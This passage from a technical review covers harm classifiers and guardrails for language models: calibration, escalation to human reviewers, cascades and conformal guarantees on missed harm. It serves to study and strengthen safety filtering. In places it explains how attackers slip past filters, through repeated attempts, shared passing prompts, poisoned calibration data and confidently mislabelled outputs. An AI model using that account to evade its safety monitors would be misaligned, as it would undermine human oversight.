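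A low average calibration error can also hide serious failures on harmful items. OLMo 2 7B had nearly the lowest calibration error of Hu's six general-purpose models, 12.7%, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its calibration error was 6% on harmless items and 31% on harmful ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 73% on harmless items and 3% on harmful ones, because it flagged almost everything.

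Newer designs try to build in better calibration. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier trained to predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", learns to react to a few suspicious phrases. Their classifier, LLaDA-Guard, instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference gives the harm score. Its average calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful content above harmless content. LLaDA-Guard also gave relatively few wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The number of such verdicts is more useful for planning escalation than the average error, because these mistakes would never reach a reviewer.

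### Reasoning before the verdict

Some newer harm classifiers write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a dataset of safety verdicts with reasoning, then ran it with and without the reasoning step. In both cases, they took the score from the probabilities of the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the verdict.

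Reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, but at the default threshold, the reasoning version wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts, far more than most services would accept. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold until the false positive rate was 1%, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. The same pattern appeared in general-purpose models and in models with built-in reasoning. The gap narrowed when the allowed false positive rate rose to 3% or 5%.

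This happened because reasoning pushed scores towards 0 and 1. Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the score. For a harmless request to write a short video script about making money with AI tools, the probability of "unsafe" began at 9%. As the reasoning turned to get-rich-quick schemes and people vulnerable to scams, the probability rose to 99%. The average score across many false alarms climbed in the same way.

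A strict threshold cannot work when many safe and harmful texts have the same top score. Suppose a filter scores 1,000 safe texts and 200 harmful ones, and after reasoning, 30 of the safe texts and 150 of the harmful ones score exactly 1. A 1% false positive rate allows ten false alarms. The filter must flag either everything with a score of 1, which gives 30 false alarms, or nothing, which catches no harmful texts. Semantic entropy had a similar problem when right and wrong answers were tied at zero. Real scores are rarely tied so completely, but *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one reasoning classifier's scores were at 0 or 1. At a 1% false positive rate, that classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall. A classifier that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

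Polarised scores are a problem for escalation too, because they leave almost no cases with middling scores to send to a reviewer. Asking the model to state its confidence does not help much. Chegini and colleagues measured recall at a 1% false positive rate for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. With reasoning, recall was 15.5% using the model's stated confidence and 16.8% using its token probabilities. Without reasoning, it was 10.0% using stated confidence and 30.6% using token probabilities.

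Two remedies worked better. Instructing QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%. In a test on detecting unsupported answers rather than harmful ones, averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning gave 58.0% recall, compared with 39.2% and 51.8% for the separate runs. Averaging requires running the model twice.

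Reasoning does not always make calibration worse. Hu found a calibration error of 10.9% in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason, compared with 36.8% in the ordinary version. However, the ordinary version flagged 85% of harmless items, which left a lot of room for improvement. Hu also did not measure recall at a 1% false positive rate, so an operator should test a reasoning classifier at the false positive rate planned for deployment.

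### Reviewing the most uncertain or the most toxic

Human reviewers can check only a small share of what passes through a large service. Many services send them the content with the highest harm scores. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with sending the content whose scores are closest to 0.5.

The researchers trained toxicity classifiers on about 200,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, written between 2004 and 2015, of which 9.6% were toxic. They tested the classifiers on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. The news comments were written between 2015 and 2017, and about 2.5% were toxic. They simulated a real deployment, where topics and vocabulary differ from the training data. All the classifiers used the language model BERT, with five methods of estimating uncertainty, including averages over ten separately trained copies.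 The share of comments sent for review ranged from 0.1% to 20%.

To compare the strategies, Kivlichan and colleagues defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. If reviewers are always right, the combined system gives a correct verdict when the classifier was right anyway or when it was wrong and a reviewer corrected it. So

combined accuracy = accuracy + review share × review efficiency.

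For example, the plain classifier was right on 92.3% of the Wikipedia comments. If reviewers check 10% of comments and the classifier was wrong on 40% of those, combined accuracy is 92.3 + 0.1 × 40, or 96.3%. If reviewers checked a random 10% instead, review efficiency would be 7.7% (the classifier's overall error rate) and combined accuracy would be 93.1%.

Reviewing the most uncertain comments raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points over reviewing the most toxic ones. The combined system's AUROC rose by about 0.01. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive when harmful content is rare, rose by about 0.05. The AUROC gain is small, but on the Wikipedia comments it was larger than the gain from any change to the classifier itself.

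Ranking by uncertainty lost its advantage as reviewers checked a larger share of comments. With standard training, ranking by toxicity began to find more errors once reviewers checked about 2% of the news comments. On Wikipedia, it did so at roughly 10% to 15%, apart from a brief lead at 2%. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that false alarms were more common than misses, so a long enough list of the comments rated most toxic would include most of the errors. With a training method that gives less weight to easy examples, ranking by toxicity caught up with ranking by uncertainty but did not overtake it.

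A count of errors can be misleading here because it treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of 10,000 comments, 350 of them wrongly, and misses 100 toxic ones. Reviewers have time for 500 comments. The table compares the two strategies, with invented figures for the second.

| Reviewers check | False alarms corrected | Misses corrected | Review efficiency | Loss avoided if a miss costs 50 and a false alarm 1 |
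|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 most toxic | 350 | 0 | 70% | 350 |
| The 500 most uncertain | 150 | 60 | 42% | 3,150 |

Ranking by toxicity corrects more errors in this example, but ranking by uncertainty prevents nine times as much loss. If the service only removes comments after a person approves, reviewers also have to see the most toxic ones. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest mixing the two rankings then.

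Good calibration did not guarantee a good choice of comments to review, and standard calibration measures were a poor guide to how well the combined system worked. A better guide was how well uncertainty ranked the classifier's errors. Hu's results are consistent with this. Temperature scaling does not change which items a reviewer gets, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. When Hu set aside the less confident half of the items for review, the error rate on the other half fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo, even though OLMo had the lower calibration error.

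### Reviewers who make mistakes

The largest simplification in Kivlichan and colleagues' study is the perfect reviewer. No people took part. The simulation replaced the classifier's verdict with the dataset's label whenever it sent a comment for review. If reviewers are wrong on some of the comments they check, the formula becomes

combined accuracy = accuracy + review share × (review efficiency − reviewers' error rate).

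In the earlier example, reviewers who are wrong on a quarter of these comments would raise accuracy from 92.3% to 93.8% instead of 96.3%. If they are wrong on 40%, accuracy would stay at 92.3%, because they would introduce as many errors as they correct.

An error rate of a quarter is plausible, since the most uncertain comments probably include many on which raters disagree. Reviewers might do much better on the most toxic comments, so the assumption probably favours the uncertainty strategy. When the policy is vague, "error rate" may not have a clear meaning. Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledge that real moderators may find some comments difficult in unexpected ways, and they leave testing with people to later work.

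### Which cases are worth a review

If a harmful pass and a wrong block are equally bad, review helps most when the score is near 0.5. With the earlier losses of 50 for a harmful pass and 1 for a wrong block, it helps most at much lower scores. The table shows how much expected loss a perfect reviewer would eliminate at each probability of harm.

| Probability of harm | Filter's decision without review | Expected cost that a review would eliminate |
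|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Pass | 0.05 |
| 1% | Pass | 0.50 |
| 2% | Block | 0.98 |
| 10% | Block | 0.90 |
| 50% | Block | 0.50 |
| 90% | Block | 0.10 |

If a review costs 0.2, it is worthwhile for any output with a probability of harm between 0.4% and 80%. An operator without enough reviewers for all of these should start with the outputs closest to the 2% blocking threshold. A queue that prioritizes outputs near 50% would miss those at 1%, where a review is worth about as much. Calibration matters when wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing an output have unequal costs, because the operator has to know which classifier scores correspond to a 2% probability of harm. It doesn't affect the order of the queue when the costs are equal.

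### Predicting when a moderator will be wrong

Bachar and colleagues trained a simple regression model to decide when a language-model moderator needs a human check. The moderator answers with a single digit for "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The regression model then predicts whether the answer is right, using the probabilities of the possible digits, the moderator's stated confidence, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers. If the predicted chance of being right is too low, the case goes to a person. Bachar and colleagues also tried having the moderator reason first, but left this out of the main results because it inflated confidence and harmed calibration, in line with Chegini and colleagues' findings.

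The tests used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in twelve languages. On the texts, the predictor distinguished GPT-4o mini's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single measure of uncertainty. For GPT-4o, the gain was negligible (0.906 compared with 0.905). Results on the videos were mixed, and for several models the predictor did no better than a single measure.

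For GPT-4o mini on the texts, the reported cost fell from $132 with the best single measure to $38 with the predictor, and the number of human reviews fell from 331 to 148. But $38 cannot be the full cost, because the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Accepting every answer would have cost $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 per error, and Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of that, or $0.54. Their formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts the cost of each error that a reviewer catches, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice.

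The formula implies that reviewers caught about 100 of the 150 errors. The other 50 would cost about $42, bringing the total to about $122. On the same basis, choosing cases with the best single measure would cost about $220. The predictor therefore saves about $100 compared with that cruder method, but almost nothing compared with having no reviewers.

That result reflects the assumed costs more than the predictor. A review that costs 0.64 times as much as an error is worthwhile only if the moderator is more than 64% likely to be wrong, and the moderator was wrong in about 68% of the cases the predictor sent to reviewers. If an error cost 50 times as much as a review, the break-even point would be 2%, and the same predictor would be very valuable.

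Bachar and colleagues propose handling the two inconclusive answers differently, sending cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and using gaps in the policy to update the guidelines. Costs rose when they removed these answers from the predictor's inputs, most clearly for two Gemini models, so the answers help predict errors. The experiment did not test whether the moderator gives the right reason for an inconclusive answer. A moderator that answered "inconclusive definition" whenever a case was difficult could help the predictor and still send the policy team the wrong cases.

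Whether confidence is useful for deciding when to escalate can depend on the model. A more recent paper, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), found that a model called Jev was right in 69.5% of decisions drawn from six online communities. Its confidence was at least 0.8 in 48.7% of cases, and it was right in 84.5% of those but only about 55% of the others. Leaving the others to people would therefore make sense, although about one in six of the automated decisions would still be wrong. Another model, Laya, had confidence scores that often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the same rule would be of little use.

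### From cheap classifiers to costly ones

In a cascade, a small, fast classifier scores every output and escalates unclear cases to a larger classifier, which sends any that remain unclear to people. Suppose a service checks 100,000 outputs a day, and the large classifier uses 20 times as much compute per output as the small one. Running the large classifier on everything uses 2 million units of compute. If the small classifier settles 90% of the outputs, the cascade uses 100,000 units for the first stage and 200,000 for the second, or 15% as much.

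The range of scores that counts as unclear should depend on the harm from errors and the cost of further checks, as with human review. Escalating only outputs that score between 30% and 70% would save money but pass outputs with a 10% chance of being harmful, which the filter should block or check. A range from 0.4% to 80% would be safer but may include so many outputs that it saves less money.

A reasoning classifier is a natural second stage because it is slower and often more accurate. However, its scores are usually close to 0% or 100%, which makes them a poor guide to which cases a person should review. The system could instead send people the cases on which the two classifiers disagree. If the first gives an output a 40% probability of harm and the second gives it 0.1%, the disagreement is informative even though the second score is close to zero. This approach would need testing, because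 two classifiers with similar training data may make the same mistakes.

### Mistakes that nobody reviews

Escalation cannot correct a harmful output that the classifier confidently labels safe. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that labels photos of cats, where a person checks only the photos the model is uncertain about. A cascade has the same limit. If the first classifier scores 40 of a service's 200 harmful outputs below the escalation range, at least those 40 will pass, even if every later judge is perfect.

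Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In Hu's study, the error rate among the more confident half of the verdicts ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5 32B to 33.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Confident misses can also occur when the classifier's policy differs from the operator's. ShieldGemma, a harm classifier whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items. If an operator forbids an item outside those four types, a low score may be correct under ShieldGemma's policy but still be a miss under the operator's. Confident false alarms occur too, and Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to associate toxicity with a dialect or words that a group has reclaimed.

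A service that reviews only uncertain cases also gets a skewed sample of its filter's errors. Its records will contain many borderline errors and almost no confident ones, so retraining on those records will improve the classifier near the decision boundary but won't correct its confident errors.

Random checks avoid this bias but find few of the classifier's misses. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), considered a system that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time, it misses hate speech on one page in 20,000. Someone checking pages at random would have to look at about 20,000 to find one miss, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms.

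They instead paid people to find the misses. Workers submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong, and trusted judges checked the submissions. The payment for a confirmed error rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents.

Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to get the incentives right. In the first version, workers had to wait up to several hours for a result and could not tell how well they were doing. The researchers then showed them the classifier's verdict immediately, but workers mostly submitted harmless pages it had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some sent random web addresses and disputed correct verdicts. The final version had separate tasks for misses and false alarms, which let the system reject irrelevant submissions at once.

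Attenberg and colleagues compared this with a standard check that samples equally from each range of confidence scores, so it includes more uncertain pages than a purely random sample would.

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the standard check | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |

A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence, while the standard check mostly found errors near the decision boundary. A new classifier trained on some of the workers' errors did well on the rest, so these errors had features in common that the original classifier had failed to learn. A classifier trained on either method's errors did poorly on the other's, which suggests that the two methods find different weaknesses.

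The workers were looking for failures, so these percentages do not estimate how often the classifiers fail in normal use. To estimate that, an operator needs a random sample that includes outputs the filter passed with high confidence, even though most of the sample will be harmless. The study is also from 2011 and concerned web pages, and a modern harm classifier will miss different things. But the method is easy to apply to language models, since people already write jailbreak prompts for free. Paying them more for the attacks that a classifier most confidently labels safe would direct their effort to the failures that escalation based on uncertainty misses.

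## What conformal methods guarantee

The operator of a filter that makes confident mistakes may still want to limit how often they occur. Conformal methods use held-out cases with known labels to set a threshold that keeps a chosen error rate below such a limit. Unlike Chow's rule, they work with any score, however badly calibrated. According to *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal methods in the late 1990s.

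### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The basic version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Suppose a harm classifier gives each output a probability for several categories, such as "violence", "fraud" and "acceptable". The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier and choose a score for how badly a label fits an output, such as 1 minus the label's probability.
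2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of n held-out outputs that people have labelled.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the operator will accept.
4. For a new output, return every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

The set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 held-out outputs and an α of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new output in with the held-out ones would not change their joint distribution. The new output's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

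A filter that only passes or blocks can use the same reasoning on harmful outputs alone. Suppose an operator has 99 held-out outputs that people have labelled harmful, and is willing to miss 10% of harmful outputs. The filter should block every output with a harm score at or above the tenth lowest of the 99. Nine of the 99 score below that threshold, and a new harmful output has a 10% chance of scoring below it.

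### Conformal risk control and its sample size

Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss that never rises as the filter gets stricter. Let λ be the filter's strictness, R(λ) its average loss on n held-out cases, and B the largest loss that one case can cause. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the least strict setting for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term allows for the next case having the largest possible loss. The expected loss on that case is then provably at most α.

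If a harmful pass has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of harmful passes among the n held-out cases. To keep harmful passes at or below 0.1%, an operator needs at least 999 cases even if none is a harmful pass, and 1,999 if one is. With 998 cases, the only solution is to block everything. Graded losses can require far more data. If the worst harmful pass has a loss of 50 and the limit on the average loss is still 0.001, the minimum is 49,999 cases.

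The limit also depends on which cases the operator collects. With 999 randomly chosen outputs, the method limits harmful passes as a share of all outputs. If only 1% of outputs are harmful, a limit of 0.1% still lets the filter pass up to a tenth of the harmful ones. To limit the filter to missing 0.1% of harmful outputs, the operator needs 999 harmful examples, and finding them by random sampling would mean labelling about 100,000 outputs.

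The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of held-out cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a 10% limit on missed pixels in medical images of polyps, using 1,000 held-out images. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean miss rate was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that one threshold meets the limit needs more cases. For a threshold fixed in advance, a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a harmful pass, because 0.999^2,995 is just under 0.05.

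### The labels decide what the limit covers

These formulas limit the rate of whatever the labels record, and none of them includes a term for harm. Conformal abstention (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024, cited in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, 2026) uses labels for correctness, so it limits the rate of wrong answers.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026), "aligned" means only that an answer matches a reference answer. The method measures semantic entropy over ten samples. For each entropy threshold, it computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the answers that the threshold would let through. It then uses the most permissive threshold whose limit stays below the target error rate, or reports that the target is unattainable if there is none.

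The table gives results for a 5% target on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, over 100 random splits of the data. The last two columns cover only the splits in which the method found a threshold.

| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Splits with no threshold | Error rate among answers | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 | 4.2% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 0 | 4.0% | 62% |
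| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 34 | 3.8% | 24% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 | 5.7% | 30% |

Dong and Shinnou's main theorem divides the permitted chance of failure among all the candidate thresholds, but their published algorithm gives each threshold the full chance and keeps the most permissive one that passes. They justify this as testing the thresholds in a fixed order, but such a test has to stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues. With Vicuna 13B on a second dataset, the algorithm found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%. An operator should use the version in the theorem.

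Even a flawless conformal guarantee would not limit harm, because it counts errors by comparing answers with a reference answer. Accurate bomb-making instructions would match the reference and count as a success, while a refusal would count as an error. If every user asked for forbidden information, a system could stay within a 5% error limit while violating the policy with every answer.

The same procedure would limit harm if people labelled the held-out answers as harmful or acceptable, and semantic entropy could still be the score. But this guarantee requires examples of harm, and an uncertainty filter was appealing because it didn't need any.

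### A valid limit with a useless score

A conformal method meets its target even if the score is a random number. Suppose an operator wants to pass at most 10% of harmful outputs. A random score is equally likely to be high for harmful and harmless outputs, so a threshold that blocks 90% of the harmful ones also blocks 90% of the harmless ones.

The next table extends the example to better and worse scores. It assumes that scores for harmful and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

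| AUROC of the score for harm | Harmful outputs passed | Harmless outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 10% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.76 | 10% | 61% |
| 0.92 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.98 | 10% | 4% |

All five filters have the same guarantee. The camera-only robot filter in the pouring task had this problem too. An operator cannot tell from a certified miss rate of 10% alone whether a filter's score detects harm. To distinguish a good score from a useless one, the operator also needs the false positive rate at that setting.

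### All outputs or only those that pass

A limit on harmful passes can apply to all requests or only to the requests that get an answer. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests and its filter lets 500 answers through, a coverage of 5%. A 1% limit over all requests permits 100 harmful answers, which is 20% of the answers that users receive. The gap between the two rates grows as the filter gets stricter.

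Conformal risk control with a loss of 1 for each harmful pass gives the first kind of limit. The same method can't be applied directly to the second, because the rate of harm among answers can rise as a filter gets stricter. If 5 of 100 answers are harmful and a stricter setting withholds 50 harmless ones, the rate goes from 5% to 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise like this, their formula can leave the expected loss arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

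Two later papers look for conditions under which non-monotone losses can still be controlled. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the number of held-out cases must be large compared with the logarithm of the number of candidate thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee from stability, roughly how little the chosen threshold depends on any one case. Dong and Shinnou avoid the problem by computing a separate confidence limit for each threshold.

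A limit on the answers alone can also force a system to withhold a lot. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a share μ of all outputs is bad and the target among released outputs is α, the system has to withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them. A 72-billion-parameter model that extracted names from text had an average error of 24%. To reach 10%, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs, and that minimum assumes a perfect score that withholds only bad outputs. With a random score, withholding outputs would not change the error rate among the rest, so the system could meet the target only by withholding everything.

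### ConformalGuard limits false positives

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, calibrate a filter for phishing and spam using legitimate emails only. For a new email, they compute

p = (1 + number of held-out legitimate emails with a score at least as high)/(n + 1).

A small p means that few legitimate emails look as suspicious as the one being checked. The system clears an email if p is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst if p is between 0.01 and 0.10, and sends it to a specialist if p is between 0.005 and 0.01. It automatically blocks the email if p is 0.005 or less. At most 1% of legitimate emails should get a p of 0.01 or less, but there is no limit on how many malicious emails get through.

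The calibration set had 2,000 legitimate emails, and the test set had about 8,000 emails, roughly half of them malicious. The scores came from three models. The table compares the conformal threshold with an ordinary one chosen on separate validation data, both with a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Ordinary threshold: false positives | Ordinary threshold: malicious emails caught | Conformal threshold: false positives | Conformal threshold: malicious emails caught |
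|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

With GPT-4o, the filter met its guarantee but missed 44% of the malicious emails. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores and Claude eleven, so many emails were tied and there were few distinct thresholds to choose from. At a target of 0.1%, the filter with Claude caught 4% of malicious emails. Averaging three randomised runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and raised its catch rate at the 1% target to 73%. Bista and colleagues would not deploy the original GPT-4o version at that target.

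The comparison may overstate the conformal method's advantage. If an ordinary threshold had flagged no more than 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, it would be very unlikely to flag 4% of similar test emails. The 4% rate more likely comes from how the ordinary method treats emails tied at the cutoff. An ordinary threshold that handled ties correctly might give the same result as the conformal one.

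Bista and colleagues tested whether the false positive limit held when the test data differed from the calibration data. When they calibrated BERT on legitimate Enron emails and tested it on legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection, its false positive rate was 2.1%, twice the target. With the datasets swapped, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both directions.

### C-SafeGen limits a classifier's own score

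*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies a harm classifier while the answering model is still writing. It splits the text into claims, ending each one where the model gives a high enough probability to a full stop or a new line. If the classifier rates the text so far as too likely to be unsafe, the system deletes the latest claim and the model writes another. If the model gets stuck, the system disturbs the model's stored internal state to produce more varied text.

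Kang and colleagues certify a setting by running it on held-out prompts, averaging the classifier's probability that each answer is unsafe, and computing an upper confidence limit on that average. They tested two Llama models on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench with GCG suffixes. Every setting certified for a limit of 10% stayed below it in testing. The system took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with stored intermediate results. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40.

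The certificate limits the average probability of harm that the classifier assigns, not the rate of harm that people would find. Suppose the limit is 6% and the classifier gives 80 harmful answers out of 1,000 a 1% probability each of being unsafe. Those answers add less than 0.1 percentage points to the average, but they alone make the true rate of harm 8%. This is a real risk because the study used Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which both missed many harmful items in other researchers' tests. The system also removes text that the same classifier rates as unsafe, so the remaining harm will tend to be the kind that the classifier misses.

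The proof of one of the theorems limits only the average risk across answers, although the theorem is worded as if it limited the risk of each answer. An average risk of 10% could mean that one answer in ten is certain to be unsafe and the rest are safe. Kang and colleagues report no test on shifted data, and they acknowledge that new kinds of queries or attacks could undermine the limit.

### How many samples before an unsafe one

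A chatbot whose first answer is safe may give an unsafe one if the user keeps asking for new answers. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a lower bound on the number of answers a model will give to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. The true number should be at least that high for 90% of prompts.

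If each answer to a prompt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe answer comes after 1,000 attempts on average. The 90% lower bound on the number of attempts is only 106, because the chance of 105 safe answers in a row is about 90%.

Unsafe answers may be too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. Davidov and colleagues treat this like a medical trial that ends before some patients have died. They first train a model to predict the bound, then check its predictions on held-out prompts. For each held-out prompt, they draw either no answers or enough to test the prediction, with probabilities chosen to make the best use of a fixed sampling budget. If a prompt had a 1 in 5 chance of selection and was selected, it counts five times, to stand in for similar prompts they skipped.

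The method was tested on about 99,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, for which a small Llama model generated some 30 million completions. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget. A simpler way of allocating samples gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, supplied the labels, so "unsafe" again means flagged by a classifier. The 90% is also a rate across all prompts. If 900 of 1,000 prompts are innocuous and their bounds always hold, the bounds could fail for all of the other 100 and still meet the 90% rate. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that the 90% applies to prompts selected for especially high or low bounds. The method allows one answer to influence the next, but it requires the prompts to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the experiments did not test a change in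 that distribution.

### A limit on missed attacks

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, limit the error that ConformalGuard does not limit. They use a general-purpose language model as the harm classifier. Many such models give developers a verdict but no probability, so developers have no threshold to adjust. Jawad and colleagues instead vary the instructions that describe the policy and certify the versions that miss few enough labelled attacks.

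Testing many sets of instructions requires more data, because one of them may pass by luck. An operator needs 22 attacks with no misses to be 90% sure that a single set misses at most 10% of attacks, and 51 to be equally sure about whichever of 20 sets tests best.

In tests on instructions hidden in documents, with GPT-5.4 mini as the classifier, the better of the two methods missed 1% of attacks and passed 78% of harmless inputs at a limit of 10%. At a limit of 30%, it missed 18% and passed 89%. Every certified set of instructions stayed within its limit on test data. The other method, which writes all 20 sets before testing any, certified none of them in 4 of 12 settings.

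A safety filter needs this kind of guarantee because the labels mark attacks and the limit applies to missed attacks. The guarantee still assumes that future attacks resemble the labelled ones, and Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the attack mix, the users or the classifier can invalidate it.

### People who choose their inputs

Exchangeability is plausible when nobody adapts to the filter, but attackers do. After the operator sets a threshold using a held-out set of attacks and switches the filter on, people look for inputs that score below the threshold. The later attacks differ from the held-out ones because people selected them for getting through.

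Suppose a filter misses 1% of attacks. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, even though the 1% limit holds for each attempt. After a success, the attacker can reuse and share the prompt. If 5% of harmful requests use a prompt that always passes, the miss rate rises to about 6%, and if all of them do, it rises to 100%.

Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts against GPT-4o mini as the classifier. When attackers could try each attack up to 100 times, instructions from one ordinary optimiser let 80% of attacks through, while instructions certified for a 10% limit let through at most 7%. This result is encouraging, but the experiment used only one way of varying the attacks, and the certificate does not cover repeated attempts.

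ConformalGuard's limit on false positives is harder for attackers to break. People who send phishing emails can change their own messages, but this doesn't affect the false positive rate, which depends only on legitimate emails. They could still break the limit by getting their emails into the calibration set or by influencing what legitimate emails look like. A limit on false positives can therefore survive most attacks, but a limit on misses is more vulnerable because it depends on emails written by people trying to evade the filter.

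### Groups, weights and worst cases

An overall limit on errors can allow many failures in a rare group. If credentials make up 2% of all fields, a 1% overall limit allows half of the credentials to be wrong. One solution is to calibrate each group of cases separately. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for language models that call other software, where a wrong recipient, account or credential can do more damage than other errors. The operator has to know which group each new case belongs to and label enough cases in every group. A limit of 0.1% in each of 20 groups requires at least 19,980 labeled cases, and a new type of attack may not belong to any of the groups.

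If the mix of inputs changes in a known way, the operator can reweight the held-out cases. For example, if requests about code rise from 10% to 30% of traffic, each held-out code request gets three times its old weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds after reweighting, provided that the weights are right and the same input is as likely to be harmful as before. Reweighting cannot help with an attack that has no counterpart in the held-out data, because there are no matching cases to reweight. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) studies how to detect such attacks in a stream of prompts, which could at least show an operator when to collect new labels.

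Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a robust version, which assigns each held-out case the worst loss that any permitted change to the input could cause. For a text filter, an attack might count as missed if any of 100 rewordings gets through. The operator must specify the permitted changes in advance and find the worst one for each case. The filter will usually have to block more harmless outputs, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that use other changes.

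### Adjusting the threshold after each output

Online methods give up on exchangeability and correct the threshold as losses occur. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe one of these, conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024. After each decision, the system updates its strictness λ by

new λ = λ + η(loss − α),

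where η is a step size. With a target α of 1% and a step size of 0.1, a harmful pass raises λ by 0.099 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.001.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates to λ. Suppose the filter blocks everything once λ reaches 1. Then λ can never exceed 1.099, because no harmful output can pass and raise it further. If λ starts at 0.5, the average loss over 10,000 outputs is at most about 1.06%, and this bound approaches 1% as the number of outputs grows. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses every input. The method requires that a strict enough filter makes the system safe, which blocking everything achieves if withholding an answer does no harm.

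An average over time allows bursts of harm. After 9,900 safe outputs, λ would have fallen by 9.9, and an attacker could then get about 100 harmful outputs through before the filter recovered. Setting a minimum value for λ prevents this without weakening the guarantee. The average also includes blocked requests, so the rate of harm among released answers can be much higher than 1%.

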